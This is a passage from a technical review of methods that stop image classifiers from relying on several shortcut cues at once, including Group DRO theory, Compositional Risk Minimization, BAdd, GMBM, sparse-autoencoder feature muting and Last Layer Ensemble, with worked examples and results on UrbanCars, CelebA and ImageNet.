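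Seven ten-valued shortcuts and ten digits allow 100 million combinations, but MNIST, which supplies the digits, has only 60,000 training images, so nearly all groups must be empty. Empty groups can't explain why these methods already failed with one labelled shortcut, because that case has only 100 groups, and even the small ones would have about 200 images each if all 60,000 were used. Unlabelled shortcuts are a more likely cause, since models trained with upweighting or Group DRO relied less on the labelled cue but still relied heavily on the other six. Regularization may also matter. Sagawa and colleagues found that Group DRO needs a strong penalty on large weights, but on Biased MNIST every method did best with a weak one.

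The number of recorded attributes can also overstate the number of usable shortcuts. The network in this experiment hardly used the digit's position. Its accuracy on digits in their usual position differed from its accuracy on digits elsewhere by 2.2 to 8.7 points, depending on the method. When Shrestha and colleagues added layers that supply each pixel's coordinates, the difference grew to between 11.1 and 25.6 points.

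Learning from Failure, a method that needs no group labels, reached 56.6% on Biased MNIST. Shrestha and colleagues concluded that research should concentrate on such methods. Kim and colleagues' results on MultiCelebA suggest that group labels do help when there are a few two-valued attributes. Learning from Failure averaged 75.8% over the four alignment patterns there, compared with 78.4% for Group DRO and 79.4% for upweighting, which both use group labels.

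How an engineer defines the groups can matter as much as the number of attributes. Kim and colleagues' grouping by alignment pattern would divide Biased MNIST into 128 groups instead of 100 million. At 70% agreement, the rarest group would contain about 13 of the 60,000 images. Shrestha and colleagues compared several group definitions on GQA, a set of questions about photographs, where an ordinary network scored 44.8%. Group DRO scored 46.9% with 2 groups, 10.8% with 115, 28.6% with 1,833 and 19.4% with 133,328. Each score comes from a single training run, but the results suggest accuracy does not depend on the group count alone.

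### How much data the theory requires

Theoretical work on Group DRO asks how many samples a learner needs to bring the worst group's expected loss within $\epsilon$ of the lowest achievable value. Nguyen, Mehta and Guzmán (2024), in *Beyond Minimax Rates in Group Distributionally Robust Optimization*, start from the known answer for $M$ groups, which is, up to logarithmic factors,

$$\frac{D^2G^2 + M}{\epsilon^2}.$$

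Here $D$ measures the size of the set of allowed parameters, and $G$ measures how steeply the loss can change with them. Some problems need this many samples, so no algorithm can improve on the formula in general. The number of samples needed grows linearly with the number of groups, and each additional two-valued shortcut doubles the number of groups.

Even this is optimistic for image datasets, because the theory assumes a convex loss, which deep networks do not have, and a learner that can request a new sample from any group at any time. Someone who cannot choose which group the next photograph comes from faces the factor of 20 in the first table, because most of the effort goes into finding the rare images.

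Nguyen and colleagues show that fewer samples are enough when the groups have a property they call sparsity. This does not refer to groups with few images. A problem is $(\lambda,\beta)$-sparse if, for every setting of the parameters, some set of at most $\beta$ groups has losses at least $\lambda$ higher than all the other groups. With $P$ parameters, the requirement becomes roughly

$$\frac{MP}{\lambda^2} + \frac{D^2G^2 + \beta}{\epsilon^2}.$$

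The first term comes from finding out which groups are doing badly. The algorithm reserves some samples from every group, ranks the groups by their loss on those samples as training proceeds, and looks for the first large gap in the ranking. It then draws new training samples only from the groups above the gap. For a very small $\epsilon$, the second term dominates, and it contains $\beta$ instead of $M$. But for a network with millions of parameters, the first term would be very large. Nguyen and colleagues also give a version whose main bound does not contain $P$ when the required precision is high enough.

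They tested that version on census records from 48,842 people, divided into ten groups by race and gender, with a linear classifier that predicts income. With fewer than 400,000 draws, this version came closer to the best achievable worst-group loss than the standard algorithm did with nearly a million. More than 60% of its draws came from one group with 186 records. The experiment treated those records as the group's entire population and drew from them repeatedly, which is fine for a five-feature linear classifier, but an image network would probably memorize them.

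The sparsity condition is also hard to meet with shortcuts because it must hold for every classifier, including one that ignores them all. An ordinary classifier has much higher losses on a few groups, those where most shortcuts mislead. But if the object is equally easy to recognize in every group, a classifier that ignores the shortcuts has about the same loss on all of them, and the gap disappears. Sparsity can therefore save data early in a repair, but it helps less near the solution that the engineer wants.

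### Compositional Risk Minimization: one term for each attribute

The methods so far treat every combination of attributes as a separate group, so they learn nothing about one combination from the others. *Compositional Risk Minimization* (Mahajan, Pezeshki and colleagues, 2025) instead assumes that each attribute contributes to an image in the same way whatever it is combined with. This allows its method, CRM, to make predictions for combinations with no training images.

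Let $z = (z_1, \dots, z_m)$ contain the class and all the shortcut attributes, so that $m = k+1$. CRM assumes that the images $x$ with this combination have the probability density

$$p(x \mid z) = \frac{1}{Z(z)}\,e^{-E(x,z)}, \qquad E(x,z) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} E_i(x, z_i).$$

Each *energy* $E_i(x,z_i)$ is low when the image $x$ fits the attribute value $z_i$. An image of a truck in an alley should have a low energy for "truck" and a low energy for "urban background". The constant $Z(z)$ makes the density integrate to 1. With a class and four shortcuts, all two-valued, the model has to learn ten energy functions instead of 32 group distributions.

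Because energies add, those of observed combinations determine those of some missing ones. If Waterbirds had no pictures of waterbirds on land, their energy would still follow from the other three groups:

$$E(\text{waterbird, land}) = E(\text{waterbird, water}) + E(\text{landbird, land}) - E(\text{landbird, water}).$$

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with four round clouds of points centred at (1, 1), (−1, 1), (1, −1) and (−1, −1). An ordinary classifier trained without the last cloud has only three regions, so it assigns that cloud's points to the wrong group. CRM finds the fourth region because its centre follows from the other three: (−1, 1) + (1, −1) − (1, 1) = (−1, −1).

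### The correction for unseen combinations

Learning the densities themselves would require a generative model of images. CRM avoids this by training a classifier to predict the whole combination. A linear layer on top of the backbone computes the energies, and the probability of an observed combination is

$$\hat p(z \mid x) = \frac{\hat p(z)\,e^{-E(x,z) - \hat B(z)}}{\sum_{z' \in \text{seen}} \hat p(z')\,e^{-E(x,z') - \hat B(z')}}.$$

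Here $\hat p(z)$ is the combination's share of the training images, and $\hat B(z)$ is a learned offset that replaces $\log Z(z)$. Because $\hat p(z)$ is included, the energies do not have to account for how often a background and a class occur together.

Training cannot supply an offset for a combination with no images, and offsets do not add up the way energies do. CRM therefore computes a new offset for every combination from the $N$ training images:

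$$B^*(z) = \log\left[\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{e^{-E(x_j,z)}}{\sum_{z' \in \text{seen}} \hat p(z')\,e^{-E(x_j,z') - \hat B(z')}}\right].$$

The denominator measures how common images like $x_j$ are in the training data. Dividing by it corrects for that frequency, so the average approximates $Z(z)$, the integral of $e^{-E(x,z)}$ over all possible images. With little data, this estimate could be poor if the missing combination looks very different from everything in the training set.

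At test time, CRM uses $B^*$ in place of $\hat B$ and gives all combinations the same prior probability, unless the engineer knows the real priors. It then computes each class's probability by summing the probabilities of all combinations that contain that class. This sum becomes burdensome when attributes have many values, because every combination needs an offset even if few need images.

### How many combinations must appear in training

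Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM gives the correct probabilities if the additive assumption holds, the first-stage classifier is exact, the prior shares are right, and every test combination lies in the *discrete affine hull* of the observed ones. Each combination can be written as a list of zeros and ones with one entry per attribute value. A combination is in the hull if its list is a weighted sum of observed lists, with weights that add up to 1 and may be negative. The Waterbirds equation above uses weights of 1, 1 and −1. Mahajan and colleagues also prove that the additive assumption alone is not enough for correct predictions outside the hull.

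For $m$ attributes with $d$ values each, the smallest number of combinations whose hull can contain all the others is $m(d-1)+1$. With two classes and $k$ two-valued shortcuts, this is $k+2$, or 6 of the 32 combinations when there are four shortcuts. These six can all be common combinations, such as the five groups of one class with at most one conflicting shortcut, plus the fully aligned group of the other class. In the 8,000-image example, each of these groups would have at least about 170 images, and an engineer would need no fully conflicting images. However, the method fails if a shortcut agrees with the class in every training image. If all waterbirds are on water and all landbirds on land, the hull contains only those two combinations.

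Real datasets don't necessarily contain a well-chosen set. For combinations drawn uniformly at random, Mahajan and colleagues prove that

$$s \ge 2c\,(md + d\log d)$$

draws are enough with probability greater than $1 - 1/c$, provided $d$ is sufficiently large. Biased MNIST has $m = 8$ and $d = 10$. If ten values count as sufficiently many, about 2,060 random combinations out of 100 million would do with 90% probability. The theorem does not directly cover two-valued shortcuts, for which the exact count above is a better guide. Both results concern the number of different combinations and do not say how many images of each a network needs to learn accurate energies.

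### Experiments with whole groups removed

To test CRM, Mahajan and colleagues deleted one group from the training and validation sets of a standard benchmark but kept it in the test set. They repeated this for every group. The table gives the average worst-group accuracy for three image datasets, including MetaShift, a collection of photographs sorted by context. Logit correction adjusts a classifier's scores to compensate for group imbalance.

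| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MetaShift |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.0 | 39.0 | 60.5 |
| Group DRO | 42.3 | 67.8 | 63.8 |
| Logit correction | 75.5 | 57.4 | 68.2 |
| CRM with the learned offsets | 55.7 | 58.9 | 58.7 |
| CRM | 78.7 | 81.8 | 73.4 |
| Group DRO, no group removed | 87.3 | 91.0 | 80.7 |
| CRM, no group removed | 86.0 | 89.0 | 74.7 |

CRM did best on all three when a group was missing, and the recomputed offsets accounted for 15 to 23 points of its accuracy. Group DRO did better when every group was present. On NICO++, a larger photograph collection with up to 360 groups, CRM scored 40.3% and Group DRO 36.7%, but CRM's standard error of 4.3 points was larger than the gap between them.

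These datasets have one shortcut attribute each. Mahajan and colleagues also tested a version of CelebA with five attributes, including the class. There, CRM's lead in worst-group accuracy over the next-best method grew from 14 points to 28.9. This is encouraging for handling many shortcuts, but they did not test CRM on UrbanCars or compare it with the multi-objective method from Kim and colleagues.

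### Testing the additivity assumption

CRM allows each energy to be an arbitrarily complicated function of the image, so it can describe any single group very flexibly. The restriction lies in how groups relate to one another. Whatever visual evidence distinguishes a truck from a sedan in town must carry the same weight in the country:

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid \text{truck, town})}{p(x \mid \text{sedan, town})} = \log\frac{p(x \mid \text{truck, country})}{p(x \mid \text{sedan, country})} + \text{constant}.$$

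UrbanCars should come close to satisfying this, because a script chooses the car, background and object separately and pastes them together, but ordinary photographs may not. Suppose mud is visible on 10% of sedans in town, 50% of sedans in the country and 20% of trucks in town. If mud is the only visible detail, the additive model multiplies the odds and predicts that 69% of trucks in the country are muddy. If the real figure is 95%, because people drive trucks on farm tracks and sedans on paved roads, CRM will be wrong about the missing group. This error can't be detected from the three observed groups, because an additive model can fit any three of the four groups perfectly.

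The removal experiments partly test the additive assumption. Deleting a group lowered CRM's worst-group accuracy by 7.3 points on Waterbirds, 7.2 on CelebA and 1.3 on MetaShift. Some of that loss comes from having less data, so the assumption seems a reasonable approximation there, at least when only one combination is missing. Alavi's cat and dog networks provide related evidence for four shortcuts. Additive predictions of their accuracy in groups with several conflicts were off by 1.0 point on average, but by as much as 16 points in the worst case. That result concerns the scores of trained networks rather than the distribution of images, and the program drew those four cues without regard to the animal.

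With several shortcuts, an engineer can test CRM's assumption that attributes don't interact before relying on it. With four shortcuts, about 25 of the 32 groups have at least one image, and CRM needs only six suitable groups. The engineer can therefore remove a well-populated group, train CRM on the rest and measure its accuracy on the removed images. If accuracy is much lower than when CRM is trained on all the groups, that would suggest that those attributes interact. The test needs no new photographs, but like CRM, it requires a label for every attribute in every training image.

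## Learning each labelled shortcut separately in order to remove it

CRM still needs an offset for every combination of attributes. Other methods use the same labels without forming combinations. They learn each shortcut in a separate part of the model, use that part to keep the shortcut out of the main network, and then discard the part. Each additional shortcut adds one part instead of doubling the number of groups.

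### BAdd: supplying the shortcut during training

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, in *BAdd*, start by training a network to predict the shortcut attributes from the image. Its features for shortcut $j$ form a vector $b_j$. (A linear map of the attribute label can replace this network.) While the main classifier trains, its last layer reads the main features $h$ plus the features of all $M$ shortcuts:

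$$\hat y = \text{softmax}\big(W(h + b_1 + \dots + b_M) + \rho\big).$$

After training they drop the $b_j$ and refit only $W$ and $\rho$ on $h$ alone, so the finished classifier needs no attribute labels.

The method aims to break a cycle in ordinary training. Once a network fits the aligned images by using a shortcut, most of the remaining loss comes from conflicting images. A step that reduces this loss weakens the shortcut and raises the loss on the aligned images. There are so many aligned images that the next steps restore the shortcut. Adding the $b_j$ keeps the loss on aligned images low whatever $h$ contains, so these images have little influence on the main network.

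A calculation for UrbanCars shows how large this effect could be. Suppose the main network has learned nothing yet and the added features contribute exactly 2.94 points per shortcut, which is the log-odds of a cue that is right 95% of the time. An image's influence on a training step is proportional to $1-p$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of its true class.

| Conflicting shortcuts | Share of images | $p$ | Share of total influence |
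|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.25% | 99.7% | 4.75% |
| one | 9.5% | 50% | 90.5% |
| both | 0.25% | 0.3% | 4.75% |

The added features already predict the right proportion of each class within each combination of background and object, so the gradients towards "urban" and "country" cancel. Only evidence from the car itself can reduce the loss further. Most of the training signal comes from the 760 images with one misleading cue. Upweighting instead gives a quarter of the total weight to the 20 images in which both cues are misleading, which a network can easily memorize.

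BAdd has to learn how much to add to the class scores, whereas a related method, Bias Balance, directly adds a prior based on the shortcut (Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues, 2025, *VB-Mitigator*). The software library described in that paper also includes MAVias, which makes a similar addition without attribute labels. Because BAdd's last layer is linear, each shortcut adds its own separate term to the score. This suits independent shortcuts but cannot represent a class preference that appears only when particular cues occur together.

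The final refit is a weak point. Training does little to make $h$ encode the background, but does not prevent it. If the refit uses the original biased images, the last layer can start using any background information that $h$ still contains.

Sarridis, Koutlis and colleagues (2024), in the first version of *BAdd*, tested the design on handwritten digits whose background colour matched the digit in 99% of training images. Adding the shortcut features just before the last layer gave 98.1% accuracy on test images with random colours, while adding them after the first layer gave 74.6%. Concatenating the shortcut features with the network's own features, instead of adding them, gave 91.5%. They explain that a network using the concatenated shortcut features would fail on random colours, which implies that those features were still present at test time. The advantage over concatenation may therefore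 come as much from dropping the shortcut features at test time as from adding them during training.

On UrbanCars, BAdd did about as well as the best methods that use group labels. The table converts the published gaps into accuracies.

| Method | Training mix | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| Group DRO | 91.6 | 80.7 | 88.0 | 75.2 |
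| Domain-independent | 89.0 | 86.8 | 88.0 | 89.4 |
| BAdd | 91.0 | 86.7 | 89.4 | 87.1 |

Sarridis and colleagues did not compare BAdd with domain-independent training, which scores 2.3 points higher than BAdd on fully conflicting images and 2.0 points lower on the training mix. The multi-objective method from Kim and colleagues scores slightly higher than BAdd on both. BAdd should be easier to extend to more shortcuts, but UrbanCars has only two, so it can't test this.

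### Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation

Dwivedi and colleagues combine a similar addition with a second stage that penalizes reliance on the shortcuts. Their method, Generalized Multi-Bias Mitigation (GMBM), trains one encoder per attribute alongside the main network. For each image, it weights the encoders' features by how closely they point in the same direction as the main features:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{\cos(h,\,b_j)}}{\sum_{m=1}^{k} e^{\cos(h,\,b_m)}}, \qquad h' = h + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\alpha_j b_j.$$

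The last layer classifies the fused feature $h'$, while a second loss trains each encoder to predict its attribute.

The weights are nearly equal. On digits with two colour shortcuts, the average cosines in the mildest setting were 0.48 and 0.58, giving weights of about 0.475 and 0.525. Because the weights add up to 1, each shortcut's weight also shrinks as the number of shortcuts grows, and the encoders or the last layer need larger values to compensate.

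In the second stage, GMBM freezes the encoders and fine-tunes the classifier on $h$ alone. It splits each shortcut feature into a part parallel to $h$ and a part orthogonal to it, and penalizes only the orthogonal part $l_j$:

$$l_j = b_j - \frac{h\cdot b_j}{\lVert h\rVert^2}\,h, \qquad \mathcal{L} = \ell + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big(\nabla_h \ell\cdot l_j\big)^2,$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary classification loss and $\lambda = 0.01$.

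If an image has $h = (2, 0)$ and a single shortcut feature $b = (3, 4)$, their dot product is 6 and $\lVert h\rVert^2 = 4$, so the part of $b$ parallel to $h$ is $1.5 \times (2,0) = (3,0)$ and the orthogonal part is $l = (0,4)$. If the gradient of the loss is $(-0.5, -0.3)$, its dot product with $l$ is −1.2, and the penalty adds $0.01 \times 1.44 = 0.0144$ to the loss. Fine-tuning can remove the penalty by bringing the second component of the gradient to zero.

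### Does the penalty guarantee invariance?

The example above contradicts Dwivedi and colleagues' statement that this penalty enforces "provable invariance" to all known shortcuts. With a gradient of $(-0.5, 0)$, the penalty is zero, but the gradient's dot product with $b$ is −1.5, so moving $h$ along the shortcut feature still changes the loss. The penalty ignores the parallel part of $b$, which is substantial in practice. The cosine is 0.6 in the example, and the measured averages ranged from 0.48 to 0.70.

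The penalty also shrinks when the classifier is confident. With two classes and a linear last layer, the gradient is $-(1-p)\,w$, where $w$ is the difference between the two classes' weight vectors. An aligned image classified with 99.9% probability therefore has its penalty multiplied by $0.001^2$, or one millionth, even if the classifier relies entirely on the shortcut. Because $\lambda$ is a small fixed number, training can also lower the total loss by reducing the classification loss while leaving some penalty.

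Another problem is that $b_j$, which comes from a separate network, may not point in the direction along which the main features change when the shortcut changes. *From Hope to Safety* (2023) makes the related point that the direction that best separates images with and without a cue is not always the direction from one set to the other. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) measured the difference on a version of Waterbirds in which the background matched the bird in every training image. With a frozen backbone, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when they penalized the direction between the average features for water and land, and about 80% when they penalized the direction that a background detector used.

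When Fel and colleagues also trained the backbone but kept the penalized direction fixed, the backbone began to encode the background in another direction. Recomputing the direction every 50 steps made the penalty follow this change, and worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to 95%. GMBM's frozen encoders provide no such update.

The formal argument for GMBM does not fill these gaps. In their supplement, Dwivedi and colleagues try to prove that the first stage makes $h$ orthogonal to every shortcut feature on average. The proof assumes that the gradient at the fused feature is zero for almost every image. Under that assumption, its final equation holds whatever the angle between $h$ and $b_j$, so it does not show that they are orthogonal. In the supplement, they also predict near-zero cosines by the end of the first stage, but they report averages of 0.48 to 0.70.

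### Results on digits, faces and everyday scenes

GMBM can still be useful without a guarantee. Dwivedi and colleagues tested it on the two-colour digits and on classifying a person's gender in two datasets. The shortcuts are lipstick and heavy makeup in CelebA, and sports and kitchen objects in COCO, a collection of everyday scenes. The digit rows give accuracy when colours match the digit only by chance, and the other rows give accuracy on images that conflict with the named shortcut.

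| Test | ERM | BAdd | GMBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, colours match in 90% of training images | 82.5 | 95.6 | 96.1 |
| Digits, 95% | 57.9 | 89.0 | 91.5 |
| Digits, 99% | 25.5 | 69.5 | 74.6 |
| CelebA, lipstick | 89.1 | 93.0 | 94.5 |
| CelebA, heavy makeup | 84.7 | 91.0 | 92.0 |
| COCO, sports objects | 64.6 | 77.8 | 83.9 |
| COCO, kitchen objects | 67.4 | 83.1 | 83.4 |

Both methods improve greatly on ERM, but GMBM's lead over BAdd is less certain. In their own experiments on a different split of CelebA, Sarridis and colleagues report 95.1% for BAdd on lipstick and 92.7% on makeup, both higher than GMBM's figures. For kitchen objects, Dwivedi and colleagues report 83.35% for GMBM in their table but 82.35% in their text, and the lower figure would put GMBM behind BAdd.

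It is also unclear which part of GMBM helps. Its first stage alone has the same results as BAdd in all seven columns of the ablation table, so we can't tell from them whether the cosine weights improve on plain addition. In another experiment, Dwivedi and colleagues fine-tuned after the first stage without the penalty and reached 96.0%, 91.3% and 70.7% on the three digit settings. The full method scores only 0.1, 0.2 and 3.9 points higher, so the penalty seems to matter mainly when the shortcuts are very strong.

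There are no separate CelebA or COCO figures for people who conflict with both shortcuts, the case that produced the largest failures on UrbanCars. This comparison has no published UrbanCars result for GMBM. Every dataset here has two shortcuts, so GMBM remains untested with more than two.

### Muting features linked to a shortcut

An engineer can also remove a shortcut from a trained classifier without changing its weights. In 2026, Ahsan, Tawadros and colleagues did this with a sparse autoencoder in *Weakly Supervised Shortcut Learning Mitigation Using Sparse Autoencoders*. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites a feature vector as a longer list of units, most of them inactive, and then reconstructs the original vector. They measured each unit's correlation with the shortcut on labelled images, set the 1% most correlated units to zero, and passed the reconstruction to the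 classifier's unchanged last layer.

With 25 labelled images per group, muting raised a ResNet-50's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 67.9% to 83.3%, compared with 78.4% for DFR. On skin-lesion photographs, where coloured bandages were the shortcut, the same measure rose from 33.5% to 74.9%. With AlexNet, an older network, muting raised it on Waterbirds from 20.2% to 41.2%, but DFR reached 58.4%. Each dataset had only one shortcut, so these experiments do not show whether muting works on several at once.

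Fel and colleagues came closer with chest X-rays. They penalized a set of directions built from autoencoder features for tubes, electrode leads, printed text and image borders, but measured accuracy only across groups defined by the disease and the presence of a chest drain. The features to mute also have to be selected again for each new autoencoder. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, matched features between autoencoders trained from different random starts and found that removing a feature and removing its match had nearly the same effect for only 12% to 70% of pairs, depending on the setting.

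Wang and Lu repair features by replacing them at each cue's location. They found that this must be done before the cue's influence spreads too far for a local correction, which typically happened about two thirds of the way through a ResNet-50 on UrbanCars. Correcting before that point gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 points higher than correcting after it. The method also needs a mask for each cue in every test image.

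### When the shortcut overlaps with the true signal

When the label is gender, makeup is a harder shortcut to remove than a pasted background. In CelebA, 80.6% of women wear lipstick, but about 0.6% of men do. With equal numbers of women and men, an encoder that ignored lipstick and detected women would predict the lipstick label with 90% accuracy. The encoder's features could then contain face shape as well as lipstick. Adding these features would make it less necessary for the main network to learn face shape, and penalizing them could suppress face shape. GMBM's projection offers some protection because it does not penalize the part of $b_j$ parallel to $h$, but that part may contain lipstick too.

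Even when each feature measures only one attribute, correlations in the data can entangle them. Suppose one feature measures face shape and another measures lipstick, each as +1 or −1 plus some noise. If the ±1 values agree in 95% of images, their correlation is 0.9, and the covariance of the two features with the lipstick label is $(0.9, 1)$. Removing everything linearly related to lipstick leaves only one combination, face shape minus 0.9 times lipstick.

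| Person | Face shape | Lipstick | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| woman with lipstick | +1 | +1 | +0.1 |
| woman without | +1 | −1 | +1.9 |
| man without | −1 | −1 | −0.1 |
| man with lipstick | −1 | +1 | −1.9 |

The sign is still correct for every group, but the repair has made the aligned images hard to classify while making the conflicting ones easy. The two common groups are now so close together that a little noise will cause the classifier to confuse them.

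Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, prove that a linear transformation can remove a concept and keep the features' covariance with the label, provided the directions related to the concept do not overlap with those related to the label. This condition holds in the example, but the solution only multiplies the last column, including its noise, by about 5.3. They also prove that a last layer refitted without regularization makes the same predictions with or without this correction. The correction can help when the last layer stays fixed, as in muting, or when the refit uses regularization.

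A better remedy is to estimate the shortcut's direction from images in which it does not predict the label. In the example, the covariance with lipstick becomes $(0, 1)$, and removing that direction leaves face shape unchanged. Fel and colleagues did this on Waterbirds with 64 birds, each shown on both backgrounds, and Ahsan and colleagues used equal numbers of images from each group. For lipstick, the method needs either photographs of men wearing it or edits that add it without changing the face. About six in every thousand men in CelebA wear lipstick.

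Dwivedi and colleagues acknowledge that GMBM does not fully separate gender from makeup. On CelebA, it lowered Scaled Bias Amplification, their measure of exaggerated associations, only from 0.37 to 0.35. *Reactive Model Correction* (2024) proposes limiting the damage from removing a cue by suppressing it only in images where a detector finds it. An image of a woman without lipstick would then keep all its features, but an image of a woman wearing lipstick could still lose the signal that lipstick and gender share.

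## One last layer per augmentation

Editing images lets an engineer deal with known types of shortcut without labelling any images. The simplest way to use several kinds of edit is to train one classifier on all the original and edited images. But an edit aimed at one shortcut can leave another in place, or even make it easier to see.

### How one edit can strengthen another shortcut

Li and colleagues tested three edits separately on ImageNet, each time freezing the backbone of a ResNet-50 and retraining its last layer on original and edited images. The texture edit is *style transfer*, the repainting used to make Stylized ImageNet. The background edit cuts out the object and pastes it onto a background from another class. The watermark edit adds random Chinese, Japanese or Korean characters at a random position and size.

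| Edit used in training | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-R gap | ImageNet-9 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none (ERM) | 76.4 | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −56.2 | −5.2 |
| watermark | 76.3 | −5.8 | +14 | −69.3 | −56.2 | −5.3 |
| texture | 75.9 | −25.9 | +36 | −64.0 | −53.2 | −5.7 |
| background | 76.0 | −25.0 | +36 | −68.4 | −54.5 | −4.7 |

(The first two gaps measure reliance on watermarks, the next two on texture and the last on backgrounds. Zero is best.)

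Each edit reduced reliance on the shortcut it targeted. But the texture and background edits both raised the carton gap, the accuracy that a watermark adds on cardboard boxes, from 30 to 36 points. Li and colleagues found the reason in the edited images. A watermark usually lies over the carton, so it moves with it to the new background. Style transfer keeps the shapes of large letters and can make faint letters on a white background stand out more.

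The size of the effect is uncertain. ImageNet's validation set has 50 carton images, so a six-point change is three images, and the ImageNet-W gap, which covers all classes, hardly moved. A network trained entirely on style-transferred images gives stronger evidence. Adding a watermark raised its accuracy on carton images by 52 points, compared with 40 for an ordinary network, and raised the average probability it gave to the correct class on those images by 50 points, compared with 42.

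General-purpose augmentation can't replace targeted edits. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one training image into another and mixes the two labels in proportion to area, so a patch that shows only background still counts as evidence for the class of the image it came from. On UrbanCars, CutMix lowered accuracy from 82.3% to 51.6% on images where only the background conflicts, and from 28.4% to 10.1% on images where both cues conflict.

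### How Last Layer Ensemble works

Li and colleagues concluded that a single last layer has trouble with edits that work against each other. Their method, Last Layer Ensemble (LLE), gives each edit its own last layer, or *head*:

1. Choose one edit for each of the $K$ known shortcuts. With the unedited images, this gives $K+1$ versions of the training set.
2. Attach $K+1$ heads to one shared backbone. Each head learns to predict the class from one version only.
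3. Attach another linear layer, the *shift classifier*, which learns to predict which version an image came from. The program that made the edits supplies these labels for free.
4. If the backbone is also training, block the shift classifier's gradient before it reaches the backbone. Otherwise the backbone would learn to encode the shortcuts more clearly, because they help to identify the edits.
5. For a new image, multiply each head's class scores by the probability that the shift classifier gives to that head's version, then add up the results.

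If $s_{d,y}(x)$ is the score that head $d$ gives to class $y$, and $d = 0$ stands for the unedited version, the prediction is

$$\hat y = \arg\max_y \sum_{d=0}^{K} P(d \mid x)\, s_{d,y}(x).$$

Domain-independent training also adds up the scores of several heads, but it weights them equally and needs one head for each combination of labelled attributes. For four two-valued shortcuts, it would need 16 heads, compared with five here.

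### A prediction with three heads

On UrbanCars, LLE has a head for original images, one for background edits and one for object edits. The background edit combines the car and second object from an image of one class with the background from an image of the other. Since 95% of backgrounds match the class of their original image, the new background matches the car's class only 5% of the time. The background head can therefore learn the shortcut in reverse, so that an alley counts as evidence for a truck. The object head can do the same with objects.

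Suppose the car's shape is worth 2 points in every head and each shortcut is worth 3, close to the log-odds of a cue that is right 95% of the time. These are the scores in favour of the correct answer, "country car", for four pictures of a truck:

| Picture | Original head | Background head | Object head |
|---|---|---|---|
| forest road, cow | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| alley, cow | 2 | 8 | −4 |
| forest road, fire hydrant | 2 | −4 | 8 |
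| alley, fire hydrant | −4 | 2 | 2 |

For the truck in an alley next to a cow, suppose the shift classifier gives the three heads probabilities of 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. The combined score is $0.2 \times 2 + 0.7 \times 8 + 0.1 \times (-4) = 5.6$, and the prediction is correct.

The truck in an alley next to a hydrant is harder because the alley and hydrant match each other, as they do in an ordinary photograph of an urban car. A shift classifier that uses those cues might therefore give the original head a probability of 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each. The combined score is then $-3.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = -2.8$, so the prediction is wrong. It would be correct only if the original head got less than a third of the weight. No head has trained on images with both cues changed, and the weighted sum can only average the existing heads.

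The reversal comes from having only two classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes, a background from a random other class carries almost no information about the object.

### Results on UrbanCars

LLE did well even on fully conflicting images. Its accuracy on the training mix was 96.7%, with a background gap of −2.1, an object gap of −2.7 and a joint gap of −5.9. The next table converts these gaps into accuracies and adds two variants from Li and colleagues' supplement.

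| Method | Training mix | Only background conflicts | Only object conflicts | Both conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 97.6 | 82.3 | 86.4 | 28.4 |
| LLE | 96.7 | 94.6 | 94.0 | 90.8 |
| LLE, gradient not blocked | 97.3 | 94.0 | 94.7 | 89.6 |
| LLE, frozen backbone | 97.3 | 86.1 | 88.3 | 54.0 |

LLE beat domain-independent training, the strongest method in the same study with labels for both shortcuts, on fully conflicting images (90.8% against 89.4%) and by a wider margin on the training mix (96.7% against 89.0%). But LLE's edits used exact outlines of the car and the second object in every training image, which the script that built UrbanCars could supply. The choice of stopping point also relied on validation labels for both shortcuts.

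Blocking the gradient changed accuracy on fully conflicting images by only about one point here. Training the backbone mattered far more. With a frozen backbone, accuracy on those images fell to 54.0%, as expected from the example above. When the whole network trains, the shared backbone learns from all three versions, which probably makes the car's shape count for much more than two points in every head.

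### Are separate heads necessary?

Alavi obtained better results on UrbanCars with one ordinary classifier trained on exact edits of both cues. It reached 97.3% on the training mix, with gaps of −0.5, −2.1 and +0.5. The training setups differ, but this result shows that a single last layer can handle both edits.

One likely reason is that Alavi's default procedure edits every training image and randomizes all the covered shortcuts at once, while LLE changes one cue at a time and keeps the unedited images. Pooling LLE's three versions in equal numbers would still leave each cue matching the car's class in $(0.95 + 0.05 + 0.95)/3 = 65\%$ of images. Both cues would match in 33.25% of images and both would conflict in 3.25%, so when the cues agree, they would be right about ten times as often as wrong. The log-odds would be 2.3, down from 5.9 without edits. Randomizing both cues in every image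 brings the log-odds to zero.

Combining edits is therefore worth trying before adding heads. This is easy when the cues are in different parts of the image, as on UrbanCars, but may be harder when one edit changes the whole image. For example, applying style transfer after stamping a watermark would change the watermark too.

### Results on ImageNet

ImageNet is a better test of whether LLE works without labels. Li and colleagues chose the learning rate by ordinary accuracy and used an automatic method to separate objects from backgrounds. They froze the backbone and trained four heads, one for the original images and one for each of the three edits. The next table compares LLE with a single head trained on all four versions and with a plain average of the four heads.

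| Method | ImageNet accuracy | ImageNet-W gap | Carton gap | Stylized ImageNet gap | ImageNet-R gap | ImageNet-9 gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 76.4 | −25.4 | +30 | −69.4 | −56.2 | −5.2 |
| one head, pooled edits | 76.0 | −6.7 | +18 | −66.8 | −52.6 | −5.1 |
| four heads, plain average | 75.8 | −17.8 | +36 | −66.5 | −53.6 | −4.8 |
| LLE | 76.3 | −6.2 | +10 | −61.0 | −54.9 | −3.8 |

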